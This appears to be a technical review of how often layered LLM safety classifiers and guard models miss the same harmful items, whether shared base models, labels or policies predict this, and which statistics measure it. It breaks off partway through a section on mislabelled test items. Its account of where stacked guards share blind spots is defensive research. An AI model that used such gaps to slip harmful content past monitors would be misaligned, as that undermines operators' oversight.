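# Measuring whether shared ancestry predicts correlated errors among safety classifiers

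## Safety classifiers, their ancestry and joint failure

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies that build products on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, place such classifiers around the main model. One may check the user's prompt before the main model receives it, and another may check the response before the user sees it. Many safety classifiers are themselves language models, called guard models. A developer makes a guard model by fine-tuning a pretrained base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples labeled harmful or harmless. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced an early guard model, which Meta made by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a fairly small training set.

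A guard model judges text against a policy. *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the task with an input text *x*, either a user's query or a model's response, and a set of safety guidelines *G* that lists risk categories. The guard decides whether *x* is safe under *G*, assigns unsafe text to one or more categories and, in some designs, explains its verdict. Because the verdict depends on *G*, the same text can be harmful under one company's policy but not another's.

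Some safety classifiers give more than a plain yes or no. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024) describes a pair of IBM guards that answer yes or no with a confidence score, so an operator can choose how much confidence is enough to block an item. Qwen Guard, from Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial". In the test reported in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), Qwen Guard caught 84.0% of the harmful items when that label was counted as harmful and 46.8% when it was counted as harmless.

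A classifier can err by labeling a harmful item harmless (a miss) or a harmless item harmful (a false alarm). If an operator blocks whatever any classifier flags, a harmful item gets through only if every classifier misses it, but one false alarm is enough to block a harmless item. Operators add classifiers mainly to reduce misses.

### Why operators run several classifiers

Single guard models miss many harmful prompts. Harsh and colleagues ran 14 open guard models on 79,331 prompts, and the best still missed about 16% of the harmful ones. The 12-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard missed two thirds. An operator who cannot find one good enough filter will naturally put a second behind it.

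Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, describe production systems that combine an input filter, a guard model and sometimes a probe (a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations). They note that people rarely state the reason for combining detectors, which is that one may catch what another misses.

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful items, and 1,000 harmful items arrive. The first classifier misses 100 of them. If the errors are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100, so the joint miss rate (the share of harmful items that both classifiers miss) is 1%. If the errors coincide, the second misses the same 100 items and the joint miss rate stays at 10%. In that case, the second classifier adds to the operator's costs, and perhaps to the number of false alarms, without catching any more harmful items.

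Each added safeguard widens the gap between the joint failure rate when failures are independent and the rate when they are perfectly correlated. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten. The example concerns techniques for aligning AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to classifiers.

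Real pairs can fall anywhere between these cases. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured automated gates that decide whether an AI agent's proposed action may run. Some gates were LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models that receive an instruction and return a verdict. Another was a set of 174 text-matching rules. Yang tested the gates on 560 actions that they should have blocked, and counted a referral to a human as a catch. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A judge and the rules both missed 1.3%, compared with an expected 1.4%. Multiplying the individual miss rates therefore worked for the second pair but underestimated the joint miss rate by a factor of almost five for the first, and the individual rates gave little indication of which pair it would work for.

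Alotaibi and Ahmed reviewed published proposals for combining safeguards and found that researchers expected the safeguards to miss different things because their mechanisms looked dissimilar, but did not estimate how much the misses overlapped. Two guard models from different companies can look dissimilar and still have a good deal in common.

### Forms of ancestry

Ancestry is what two classifiers have in common by origin. Some papers use the word lineage for the same thing. It comes in five forms:

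- Shared base model: developers fine-tune both classifiers from the same pretrained model. Harsh and colleagues list Qwen3 as the base of both Qwen Guard and DynaGuard, although the two guards differ in size (4 and 8 billion parameters), so they share a model family and not one set of weights.
- Shared label source: both classifiers learn to reproduce the judgments of the same people or the same teacher model. Padhi and colleagues trained the 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian models on one pool of human annotations, in which three people labelled each prompt and response.
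- Shared training data: both classifiers learn from the same examples or from overlapping sets. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, report that one NVIDIA guard learned from the Aegis2 dataset and a second from a reasoning dataset derived from it.
- Shared written policy: both classifiers apply the same written definition of harm. The nearest example comes from LLM judges, three of which Yang gave a single instruction with the same risk dimensions to rate.
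- Direct descent: a developer fine-tunes one classifier from another. Wen and colleagues made ThinkGuard by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3.

Label source and training data can vary separately. Two teams can send the same prompts to different annotators, and one teacher model can label two entirely different sets of prompts.

In practice, related safety classifiers share several forms of ancestry at once. ThinkGuard has the same base model as Llama Guard 3 and inherits whatever Llama Guard 3 learned from its own labels. Wen and colleagues then added human labels from a public dataset, BeaverTails, and critiques written by two large language models, so ThinkGuard has several label sources. The two Granite Guardian models share annotators, a model family, a vendor and a set of risk definitions. If related models like these miss the same items, the overlap alone is not enough to identify which shared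 part is responsible.

Ancestry is also partly hidden. Feng and colleagues list Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard among the guards whose developers have not disclosed their training data. Among general language models, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A researcher who classifies such a pair as unrelated may be wrong, and enough such mistakes would make related and unrelated pairs look more alike than they are.

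### The component-sharing hypothesis

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a paper on algorithmic fairness, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems that share components, such as training data or pretrained models, will tend to fail for the same individuals or groups. They were concerned with harm to people, such as a job applicant rejected by every employer's screening software. The claim under test here is that safety classifiers that share components will likewise tend to miss the same harmful items.

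Classifiers that share a base model or training labels may also share errors. Fine-tuning on a small dataset probably leaves most of the base model unchanged, so two guards with the same base would inherit the same gaps, such as poor understanding of a dialect or a kind of slang. Annotators who misjudge one type of harm would pass that error on to every classifier trained on their labels. Feng and colleagues report a similar effect. Guards trained on two datasets with similarly skewed labels showed a particular weakness more strongly than guards trained on Aegis2 data, though the comparison covers only five models. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World (2026)* argues that the concern also applies to models from different suppliers, which can still share training data, design choices or evaluation pipelines, but it does not measure the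 overlap.

Bommasani and colleagues tested the hypothesis, with mixed results. To test the effect of shared training data, they used credit records and US census data, and trained models for two or three prediction tasks at a time. In one arm, all the models learned from the same sample of people. In the other, each model had its own sample of the same size from the same population. Models trained on the same sample generally failed on the same individuals more often, across the datasets and the four learning algorithms, even though error rates in the two arms were nearly identical. In some cases, they failed on the same individuals equally often or less often than models trained on separate samples.

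Results for shared pretrained models were mixed. On photographs of celebrity faces, classifiers trained from random weights failed together more than classifiers built on a shared pretrained model, the opposite of the prediction. Bommasani and colleagues conjecture that the models trained from scratch had all picked up quirks of the one photo collection, which wider pretraining would have diluted. The text results were roughly as they expected, with more joint failure from fitting a simple classifier on top of an unchanged pretrained model than from fine-tuning the whole model. But the text experiments included no classifiers built without a shared model, so they compare ways of adapting a shared model and don't show whether sharing one affects joint failure. Guard models are mostly fine-tuned text classifiers, so a text comparison with and without a shared model would be more relevant to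 them.

*Monoculture Robust Learning (2026)*, a later paper, cites the study as support for the hypothesis for both shared foundation models and shared data. The experiments support it fairly well for shared data, but only partly for shared models.

### Other reasons for missing the same items

Two classifiers with no shared ancestry can still miss the same items. Bommasani and colleagues make this point about human recruiters, who may reject the same applicants without any software involved, because their companies have the same needs or because the recruiters share a bias. Anyone attributing safety classifiers' shared errors to ancestry first has to address at least four other explanations.

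Some items are hard for every classifier. Harsh and colleagues found that their 14 guards caught an average of 78% of suicide and self-harm items but only 43% of threats, so almost any two of them will miss some of the same threats.

Similar accuracy can also make classifiers' errors overlap. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of accurate language models gave the same wrong answers more often than pairs of weak ones, even across different companies and architectures. Guards from one family may well have similar accuracy, and a comparison that ignores this would then attribute the effect of accuracy to family. Part of the effect is purely statistical because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, the usual correlation between two classifiers' errors can reach its maximum only when their error rates are equal.

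Some test labels may be wrong, which can make good classifiers appear to fail together. If a harmless item is labelled harmful, two good classifiers will both let it through, and both will be marked as having missed it. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, nearly three quarters of the harmful items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text with automatic toxicity scores, and count as harmful because they score above 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, 90.6% of the samples would be harmful, compared with 24.5% at 0.7. The ranking of the leading guards barely changed with the cut-off. This is reassuring about accuracy, but it does not show how much the guards' errors overlap, because the ranking could be stable even if they all "missed" many of the same borderline items.

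Finally, two classifiers may miss the same harms because both their policies leave them out. In the same benchmark, Meta's Llama Guard caught 12% of the profanity items and Google's ShieldGemma 14%, while Granite Guardian, whose developers name profanity among its risks, caught 83%. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were probably not designed to flag profanity. If so, their joint misses come from two companies making similar policy choices, and changing the base model of either classifier would not help. Such overlap counts as shared ancestry if both classifiers apply the same policy document, but it is a rival explanation if two companies independently wrote policies with the same omission.

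### Predicting joint failure and causing it

"Does shared ancestry matter?" contains two questions, and the evidence that answers one may not answer the other.

An operator who runs one guard and wants to choose a second needs to predict whether a guard from another family would share fewer misses with the first. A researcher can test this by collecting many released classifiers, recording their ancestry, running them on the same items and checking whether related pairs share more misses than unrelated ones. The cause of the overlap is secondary here, because ancestry is still a useful warning if siblings fail together only because one vendor wrote one policy for both. The operator does need to know whether ancestry improves the prediction beyond facts that are easier to get, such as each guard's accuracy.

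Kim and colleagues studied this question for general language models. They regressed the overlap in errors between pairs of models on shared company, shared architecture, accuracy and other features. In their largest dataset, with 349 models, shared company and shared architecture were each associated with more overlap after accounting for accuracy. But the architectures weren't randomly assigned, and models from one company are likely to share data, annotators and training methods, so the company variable combines the effects of all three.

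A developer may have to decide whether to pay for a new base model or for new annotators so that a second guard fails on different items. That decision depends on what causes the overlap in errors. The direct evidence is an experiment that changes one component, holds the rest fixed and retrains several times, because two training runs can differ by chance. The shared-sample experiment of Bommasani and colleagues has this form.

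Whether ancestry predicts joint misses and whether it causes them can have different answers. A vendor's name may predict joint misses very well even though the base model contributes nothing, if the overlap comes entirely from the policy. A shared base model may also cause overlap yet predict it badly, because developers disclose too little for anyone to sort the pairs correctly. Without an intervention, measured overlap doesn't support a conclusion either way about cause. Yang found that item difficulty accounted for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the overlap between judges, depending on how difficulty was measured and how a miss was defined, and declined to interpret the remainder as a sign of a shared mechanism.

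## Statistics for how often two classifiers miss the same items

Researchers can check whether two safety classifiers share misses by running both on the same harmful items and recording which items each one misses. If classifier A misses 100 of 1,000 harmful items, classifier B misses 150, and both miss 60 of the same items, the resulting two-by-two table has 60 items missed by both, 40 missed only by A, 90 missed only by B, and 810 missed by neither. Nearly all the statistics for a pair are calculated from these four counts.

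| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A catches | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Both classifiers must judge the same text. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that many attack experiments break this condition because the attacker rewrites each harmful request to defeat one particular defence, so the prompt that gets past A differs from the one that gets past B. Such an experiment shows which requests an attacker can get past each defence, but not how often a single prompt gets past both, since B might well have caught the prompt that beat A.

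### Joint and conditional miss rates

The joint miss rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. If A and B missed items independently, it would be 10% × 15% = 1.5%, or 15 items. The observed rate is four times that, or 4.5 percentage points higher. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten statistics for how much classifiers differ in their errors, including the joint miss rate, which they called the double-fault measure.

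The ratio of 4 is easy to understand but hard to compare across pairs, because the maximum possible ratio depends on the classifiers' miss rates. A and B cannot both miss more than the 100 items that A misses, so their ratio can't exceed 10% / 1.5% = 6.7. The limit is 2 for two classifiers that each miss half of all harmful items, and 100 for two that each miss 1%.

An operator who already runs A can use the conditional miss rate to see what B would add. B misses 60 of the 100 items that A misses, a conditional miss rate of 60%, so adding B stops 40 more harmful items per 1,000. If the errors were independent, B would stop 85 more, so the correlation removes about half of the expected gain. The rate depends on which classifier the operator starts with. A misses 60 of the 150 items that B misses, or 40%, so adding A to B stops 90 more.

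The odds ratio is the odds that B misses an item A missed, divided by the odds that B misses an item A caught. Among A's misses, B misses 60 and catches 40, so the odds are 1.5. Among A's catches, B misses 90 and catches 810, so the odds are 0.11. The odds ratio is (60 × 810) / (40 × 90) = 13.5. It is 1 under independence and has no upper limit, even when the two miss rates differ. B is six times as likely to miss an item that A missed as one that A caught (60% against 10%), not 13.5 times, so the odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities.

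### Error correlation

The error correlation φ is the Pearson correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, one column per classifier, with a 1 for each miss. With miss rates p₁ and p₂,

φ = (joint − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

For A and B this is 0.045 / 0.107 = 0.42. Turning the formula round gives an identity that Alotaibi and Ahmed use to describe a stack of two safeguards:

joint = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

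The term p₁p₂ is the joint miss rate an operator gets by multiplying the two classifiers' miss rates, and the other term is the error in that estimate. The identity is exact when both classifiers judge the same input in parallel. It can fail when safeguards run in sequence, because a layer that rewrites the prompt changes the next layer's input.

A φ of 1 would require A and B to miss exactly the same items, and therefore equally many. B misses 50 more items than A, so at least 50 of B's misses must be items that A catches. The largest possible overlap has all 100 of A's misses among B's 150, which makes the joint miss rate 10% and φ 0.79. Yang gives the general maximum, with p₁ as the smaller miss rate:

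φ_max = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁))).

Dividing φ by its maximum gives 0.53 for A and B, which is their 4.5 points of excess joint misses divided by the 8.5 points possible.

The ceiling on φ matters when comparing pairs of classifiers. Suppose a weaker classifier C misses 40% of harmful items, including every item that A misses. Adding C to A would catch no more harmful items, yet their φ is only 0.41, slightly below the 0.42 of A and B. Ranking by φ alone would make A and C look marginally more diverse than A and B. Sibling guards could likewise score a higher φ than unrelated guards just because their accuracy is more similar.

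### Error consistency

Error consistency comes from research on vision. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image classifiers and people make mistakes on the same pictures. They counted how often two observers were either both right or both wrong, and corrected this for chance with the formula for Cohen's kappa. Applied to harmful items, where an error is a miss, the calculation for A and B has three steps:

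1. Observed overlap: both miss 60 items and both catch 810, so they are both right or both wrong on 87%.
2. Expected overlap: independent classifiers with the same miss rates would both miss 1.5% and both catch 90% × 85% = 76.5%, which makes 78%.
3. Error consistency: (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.41.

A value of 0 means that the overlap is what chance would produce, and 1 means that the two classifiers miss exactly the same items. Error consistency equals φ when the two miss rates are equal and is otherwise a little closer to zero, because both statistics divide the same 4.5-point excess, φ by 0.107 and error consistency by 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues left out the Pearson correlation, citing the argument that correlation is a poor measure of agreement. For stacked filters, φ is more practical because it can be used directly in the identity for the joint miss rate. Either statistic is enough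 if the report also gives the miss rates.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency using a model in which one classifier copies the other's result on some share of the items and answers independently on the rest. When the two have the same accuracy, error consistency equals the share of copied results. When their accuracies differ, converting error consistency to this share requires a correction factor, and the share depends on which classifier copies the other. If B copies A, the figures in the example fit a model where B copies on 50% of items and misses 20% of the rest. If A copies B, the share is 35%.

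Copying here is only a model of the overlap, and items that are hard for both classifiers would produce the same number. Geirhos and colleagues make a related point about their own measure, that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems work in a similar way. Error consistency is 0 if only one classifier catches every harmful item, however many the other misses, and it is undefined if both catch every item.

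Some of these statistics can rise when one classifier improves, which can confuse an operator who tracks them over time. Suppose A's developer releases an update that fixes 20 of the 40 items that only A missed. A now misses 80 items, B still misses 150, and both still miss the same 60. The joint miss rate hasn't changed, but the conditional miss rate of B given A rises from 60% to 75%, the ratio to independence from 4 to 5, and φ from 0.42 to 0.50. Yang saw this happen with the text-matching rules. An extra rule pack cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but other layers already caught every additional item that could have mattered. On the data where the pack had the most effect, the rules' correlation with the LLM judges went up.

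### Yule's Q, disagreement and the limits of diversity measures

Yule's Q rescales the odds ratio to run from −1 to 1. In the example it is (60 × 810 − 40 × 90) / (60 × 810 + 40 × 90) = 0.86. It always has the same sign as φ and is at least as far from zero. Kuncheva and Whitaker recommended it, partly because it is easy to calculate and equals 0 when misses are independent. Its weakness for safety work is that it equals 1 whenever one classifier misses only items that the other also misses. A and C, with miss rates of 10% and 40%, have a Q of 1, and so would two identical classifiers.

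The disagreement measure is the share of items on which exactly one classifier is right. Here it is 130 out of 1,000, or 13%, compared with 22% if the classifiers' errors were independent. The measure falls as both classifiers improve because they make fewer errors, so a low value may mean that they miss the same items or that they miss very few.

Researchers hoped that measures like these would identify which classifiers to combine. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested the idea in four experiments, and the results became less encouraging as the conditions became more realistic. In simulated teams where every classifier was about equally accurate and every pair about equally dependent, the diversity measures had rank correlations above 0.93 with the gain from majority voting. Across all 563 possible teams of three classifiers that each get exactly 18 of 30 objects right, most of the correlations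 dropped to about 0.5. In one of these teams, the errors were on average slightly negatively correlated, which ought to be ideal, yet the majority vote was right on 57% of objects, compared with 60% for each member alone. Across 14,700 teams trained on real breast cancer data, the correlations were between 0.17 and 0.38, which they judged too low to be useful for prediction. They still thought it sensible to build diverse classifiers, but considered the problem of measuring diversity unsolved.

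In Shipp and Kuncheva's study of ten diversity measures and ten ways of combining three classifiers, the double-fault measure was one of only two that correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of majority voting. This did not surprise them, because the measure is indirectly connected with accuracy. For an operator who blocks whatever either classifier flags, the connection is direct, because the double-fault rate on harmful items is the stack's miss rate. The warning applies fully to φ, Q and error consistency. For example, two classifiers that each miss 40% of harmful items independently have a φ of 0 and let 16% through, while A and B have a φ of 0.42 and let 6% through.

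### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Operators tend to think in layers, and Yang translates the joint miss rate into that unit. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate, if each of them missed items at the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates:

n = ln(joint) / ln(geometric mean miss rate).

For A and B, the geometric mean is √(0.10 × 0.15) = 12.2%, and n = ln(0.06) / ln(0.122) = 1.34. Together, the two classifiers do about as well as 1.34 independent ones. If their errors were independent, n would be exactly 2, and it can exceed 2 when classifiers tend to miss different items.

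If two classifiers have different miss rates, n stays above 1 even when one misses everything the other misses. If B missed everything that A missed, the joint miss rate would be A's own 10%, and n would be ln(0.10) / ln(0.122) = 1.10. Yang therefore reports this floor beside every n, along with how far n lies between the floor and full independence, which is 27% of the way for A and B. A high floor can make n misleading on its own. For example, Yang's study included a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the actions it should have blocked. Its pairs with LLM judges had n between 1.91 and 1.97, apparently close to independence, but their floors were between 1.83 and 1.88.

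Unlike φ, n extends to three or more classifiers without any change, since it needs only the separate miss rates and the joint miss rate of the whole stack. It does not measure how good the classifiers are. Two independent classifiers that each miss half of all harmful items score a perfect 2, but together they still miss a quarter of those items.

### CAPA and agreement when both are wrong

Some measures used in research on general language models lose some or all of their meaning when a classifier has only two possible answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and found two faults in error consistency. It counts two models as alike when they choose different wrong answers, and it ignores how confident each model is. They proposed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA),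 which keeps the kappa formula but changes both of its inputs.

For the observed agreement, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each answer, adds these products up for each question, and averages over all questions. For the agreement expected by chance, it takes the average probability that each model gives to the correct answer, and assumes that each model spreads the remainder evenly over the wrong answers. With k answers per question and average probabilities q₁ and q₂ on the correct one, this is

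q₁q₂ + (1−q₁)(1−q₂) / (k−1).

When safety classifiers return only "harmful" or "harmless", k = 2 and each answer has a probability of 1. The divisor is then 1, the averages are plain accuracies, and CAPA reduces to error consistency, as Goel and colleagues show. For A and B, CAPA is again 0.41.

CAPA differs from error consistency for guards that report a confidence score. If one guard gives an item a 51% chance of being harmful and another gives it 49%, their verdicts are opposite, but CAPA treats them as nearly the same, which is a fair description of the two models. However, CAPA then no longer measures shared misses. Suppose a guard puts 80% on the correct label for nine items in ten and 20% on the correct label for the tenth. Two copies of this guard miss identical items, so their error consistency is 1. Their CAPA is only 0.17, because the formula treats 80% confidence as an 80% chance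 of giving that answer, and two such answers would match only 68% of the time. An operator's filter acts on verdicts at a fixed threshold, so labels are the better input for measuring joint misses.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard with four answers per question, the average was 60%, against the one third expected if models chose among the wrong answers at random. This measure doesn't help with safety classifiers that only label items "harmful" or "harmless". A harmful item then has only one wrong label, so two classifiers that both miss it always give the same verdict, related or not, and the rate expected at random is also 100%. The measure can vary only for classifiers with more labels, such as guards that name a category of harm or have a "controversial" verdict.

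### Verdict agreement

Verdict agreement is Cohen's kappa computed on the classifiers' answers rather than on whether those answers are right. Annotation studies use it to check whether two people label the same texts alike. It can be computed for two safety classifiers without correct labels, but high agreement doesn't show that they make the same errors, because accurate classifiers agree whenever both are right.

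Suppose two classifiers each catch 90% of harmful items and flag 10% of harmless ones, with independent errors, on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless. They give the same verdict when both are right (81% of items) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree on 82%. Each flags half of all items, so two unrelated classifiers with the same flagging rates would agree on 50%. Verdict agreement is therefore (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64, which looks like strong similarity. Error consistency is 0, because two independent classifiers with 90% accuracy would be expected to be both right or both wrong on 82% of items. Goel and colleagues likewise criticize Cohen's kappa and related measures of similarity between language models for not adjusting for accuracy.

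Verdict agreement can also understate how many misses two classifiers share. If both miss the same 20% of harmful items, and each flags 20% of harmless items with no overlap, their verdict agreement on a balanced test set is 0.60. That is lower than the independent pair's, even though adding the second classifier would catch no more harmful items.

Verdict agreement also changes with the share of harmful items in the test set. If only one item in ten is harmful, the independent pair with 90% recall scores 0.39 instead of 0.64, even though the classifiers are the same. Using only harmful items avoids this problem, because every "harmless" verdict is then a miss, and verdict agreement equals error consistency.

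### Misses and false alarms

If an operator blocks whatever either classifier flags, sibling classifiers that share both misses and false alarms let through more harmful items than an independent pair would, but they also block fewer harmless ones. For example, if A and B each flag 10% of harmless items, together they block 19% of harmless items when their false alarms are independent and only 10% when their false alarms overlap completely. Both effects reverse if the operator blocks only what both classifiers flag.

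Pooling misses and false alarms into one error rate can produce a correlation even when two classifiers have no tendency to err on the same items. Suppose each classifier misses 30% of harmful items and flags 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent within each group. On a balanced test set the pooled φ is 0.15, because both classifiers make most of their errors on harmful items. If one of them instead misses 2% and flags 30%, the pooled φ is −0.15. Yang avoided this problem by measuring misses only on actions that the gates should have blocked and false alarms only on a separate 379 actions that they should have allowed, leaving 180 borderline actions out of both counts. The formulas above also work for false alarms if the two-by-two table counts harmless items.

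### Uncertainty for a single pair

The number of joint misses, 60 in the example, would vary a little between samples of 1,000 harmful items. The standard confidence interval for a proportion such as the joint miss rate is the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains every true rate under which a count as extreme as the observed one would not be too unlikely. At the 95% level, it runs from 4.6% to 7.7%, far above the 1.5% expected if the classifiers' errors were independent.

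The other statistics combine several counts, so the bootstrap is more convenient for them. A computer draws 1,000 items at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and keeps A's and B's results on each item together. It recalculates the statistic on this sample, repeats the process several thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. For φ in the example, the interval is roughly 0.34 to 0.50. With 200 items in the same proportions, it would be about 0.24 to 0.60.

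The two methods can give intervals of different widths for the same quantity. Yang computed intervals for the number of equivalent layers both by carrying the exact interval for the joint miss rate through the formula and by a bootstrap with 4,000 draws. The bootstrap intervals were narrower for pairs of LLM judges and about the same for pairs of a judge and the rules. In the example, the exact method gives 1.22 to 1.47, and an interval that lets all three rates vary together, as a bootstrap does, is about 1.27 to 1.41. The second interval is probably narrower because a sample with more joint misses also tends to have more misses by each classifier, and the two changes partly cancel in the formula.

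Formulas for kappa's confidence interval in older sources are worth checking, because Geirhos and colleagues note that the interval in Cohen's original paper was later shown to be wrong and that influential publications still used it. To judge whether an observed overlap could be due to chance, they simulated 100,000 experiments with independent observers. Klein and colleagues refined this method by also allowing for uncertainty about each classifier's accuracy.

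Error consistency is harder to estimate when classifiers are highly accurate. Klein and colleagues found that, even with 400 items, its confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, and wider when the classifiers were almost always right. In small samples with high accuracy, the estimate also tends to be too low, because some resamples contain no errors by one of the classifiers and so score 0. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 items and classifiers that are right about 75% of the time, and no more than 90%. A guard that is right on about 75% of harmful items misses about a quarter of them, and operators want guards that miss far fewer.

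If two classifiers each miss 5% of harmful items independently, a test of 1,000 harmful items will contain 2.5 joint misses on average. By chance alone, about one test in twelve will contain none, and about one in nine will contain five or more, at least double the expected number. With no joint misses, Yule's Q is −1, as though the classifiers were perfect complements, and the number of equivalent layers is undefined because it requires the logarithm of zero. Yang reports only a lower bound in such cases. For no joint misses in 1,000 items, the exact interval for the joint miss rate extends to 0.37%, so the pair is equivalent to at least 1.87 layers and possibly considerably more.

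A test of this size can still detect strong dependence. At a φ of 0.42, the two 5% classifiers would share about 22 misses in 1,000 items, compared with 2.5 expected under independence. The test cannot distinguish weak dependence from independence, because a φ of 0.05 would produce only about 5 shared misses. An expected count of 25 under independence requires 10,000 harmful items.

A failure to detect dependence is therefore poor evidence of independence. Yang tried to go further with an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole interval lies within a preset range that counts as close enough to independence. The main range was an odds ratio between one half and two, and none of the pairs that combined the rules with a judge passed after correction for multiple tests. For one of them, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02. All of those pairs met a looser criterion, |φ| below 0.30,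 but so did two LLM judges with an odds ratio of 8.5. φ could hardly have been large for those two because one missed very few items and the other missed many. Yang discarded the criterion and concluded only that the test had found no dependence.

### Choosing a statistic

| Question | Statistic | A and B | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm gets past both classifiers? | Joint miss rate (double fault) | 6% | 1.5% |
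| How much of what A misses will B miss too? | Conditional miss rate | 60% | 15% |
| How far wrong is multiplying the miss rates? | Ratio to independence | 4 | 1 |
| How many independent layers is the stack worth? | Multiplication-equivalent layers, with floor | 1.34 (floor 1.10) | 2 |
| Are misses associated, whatever the miss rates? | Odds ratio, or Yule's Q | 13.5, or 0.86 | 1, or 0 |
| How strong is the association between pairs with similar miss rates? | φ, with its maximum | 0.42 (maximum 0.79) | 0 |
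| How far do the classifiers succeed and fail together? | Error consistency | 0.41 | 0 |

An operator choosing between two candidates for a second filter should look at the joint miss rate and the combined false alarm rate. A researcher who wants to know whether ancestry predicts shared misses needs a measure of association, because a pair's joint miss rate depends heavily on how good the two classifiers are. The odds ratio or φ divided by its maximum is safer than raw φ when miss rates vary a lot. Intervals calculated for one pair are not valid for comparing many pairs, because the same classifier appears in several of them. Every study should publish the four counts for harmful items and the four for harmless ones, so that readers can calculate every label-based statistic discussed here.

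## Building a shared test set with sound labels and matched thresholds

The counts in a two-by-two table depend on which items the researcher chose, who labelled them, which harms each classifier's policy covers and how confident each classifier must be before it flags an item. Any of these can make unrelated classifiers look related, or hide a real overlap in errors between classifiers that share ancestry.

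### The same items, in each classifier's own format

Published scores give each classifier's error rates but not how much two classifiers' errors overlap, and they often come from different protocols. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) compares a guard for chatbot responses with scores reported by other developers. Two of those reports tested ShieldGemma-9B on versions of the same multilingual benchmark. Its F1 (a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct) was 46.8 in one report and 31.8 in the other.

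The researcher therefore has to run every classifier on the same items and keep each verdict and any confidence score. Hu (2026) did this in *Safety-Flag* for six general-purpose language models, four guards and three reference models, using about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks. Roughly half the items are harmful, and the list includes only items that every model answered. Hu released every verdict. Harsh and colleagues instead excluded outputs that ended in an error. If that removes different items for different classifiers, a pair's table no longer describes one set of items. It is safer to drop a failed item for every classifier, or to treat the failure as the operator's system would.

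Every classifier should receive the same text for each item, but the instructions around it should differ. Guard models learn to answer in a particular template, and Hu ran each guard through its native interface. General-purpose models have no such template, and small changes to the prompt can greatly change their errors. Hu asked them to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to let it pass, then swapped the letters. On a benchmark of moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of the bad actions to missing 2%, and its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. The swap reversed the dominant type of error in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, while rewording the instruction did so in only one. If several LLM judges share one prompt, they may miss the same items because of the order of the letters. Running both orders would show whether that is happening.

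Length limits can have a similar effect. Lenin and colleagues trained their guard on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and for longer responses it scores one window at the start and another at the end. Guards that read only the start of a response, up to the same limit, all miss any harm that comes later.

The choice of which items to label should not depend on the classifiers under test. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on Polish safety classifiers, describes a comparison on real user traffic in which people annotated only the texts that at least one classifier had flagged. The developers acknowledged that they could not report recall. This selection distorts measured error overlap even more, because it excludes the items that every classifier missed. In the running example of A and B, labeling only the items that either classifier flagged would remove the 60 joint misses and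 lower φ from 0.42 to −0.07.

### Wrong labels

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items marked harmful, but 20 of them are actually harmless. Two classifiers each independently miss 5% of the truly harmful items and correctly let all 20 harmless items through.

1. Each classifier misses 49 of the 980 harmful items. With the 20 mislabelled ones, its apparent misses come to 69, or 6.9%.
2. The classifiers share 2.45 real misses on average (0.25% of 980). With the 20 mislabelled items, the apparent joint misses come to 22.45, or 2.245%.
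3. Independence would predict 6.9% × 6.9% = 0.476%, so the excess is 1.769 percentage points.
4. Dividing by 0.069 × 0.931 = 0.0642 gives φ = 0.28.

The classifiers' real errors are independent, so the labels alone produce this correlation. They also make the joint miss rate look nine times as high as it is. In general, if a share r of the "harmful" items is harmless and each classifier truly misses a share m, the apparent miss rate is p = r + (1 − r)m, and

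φ = r(1 − m) / p.

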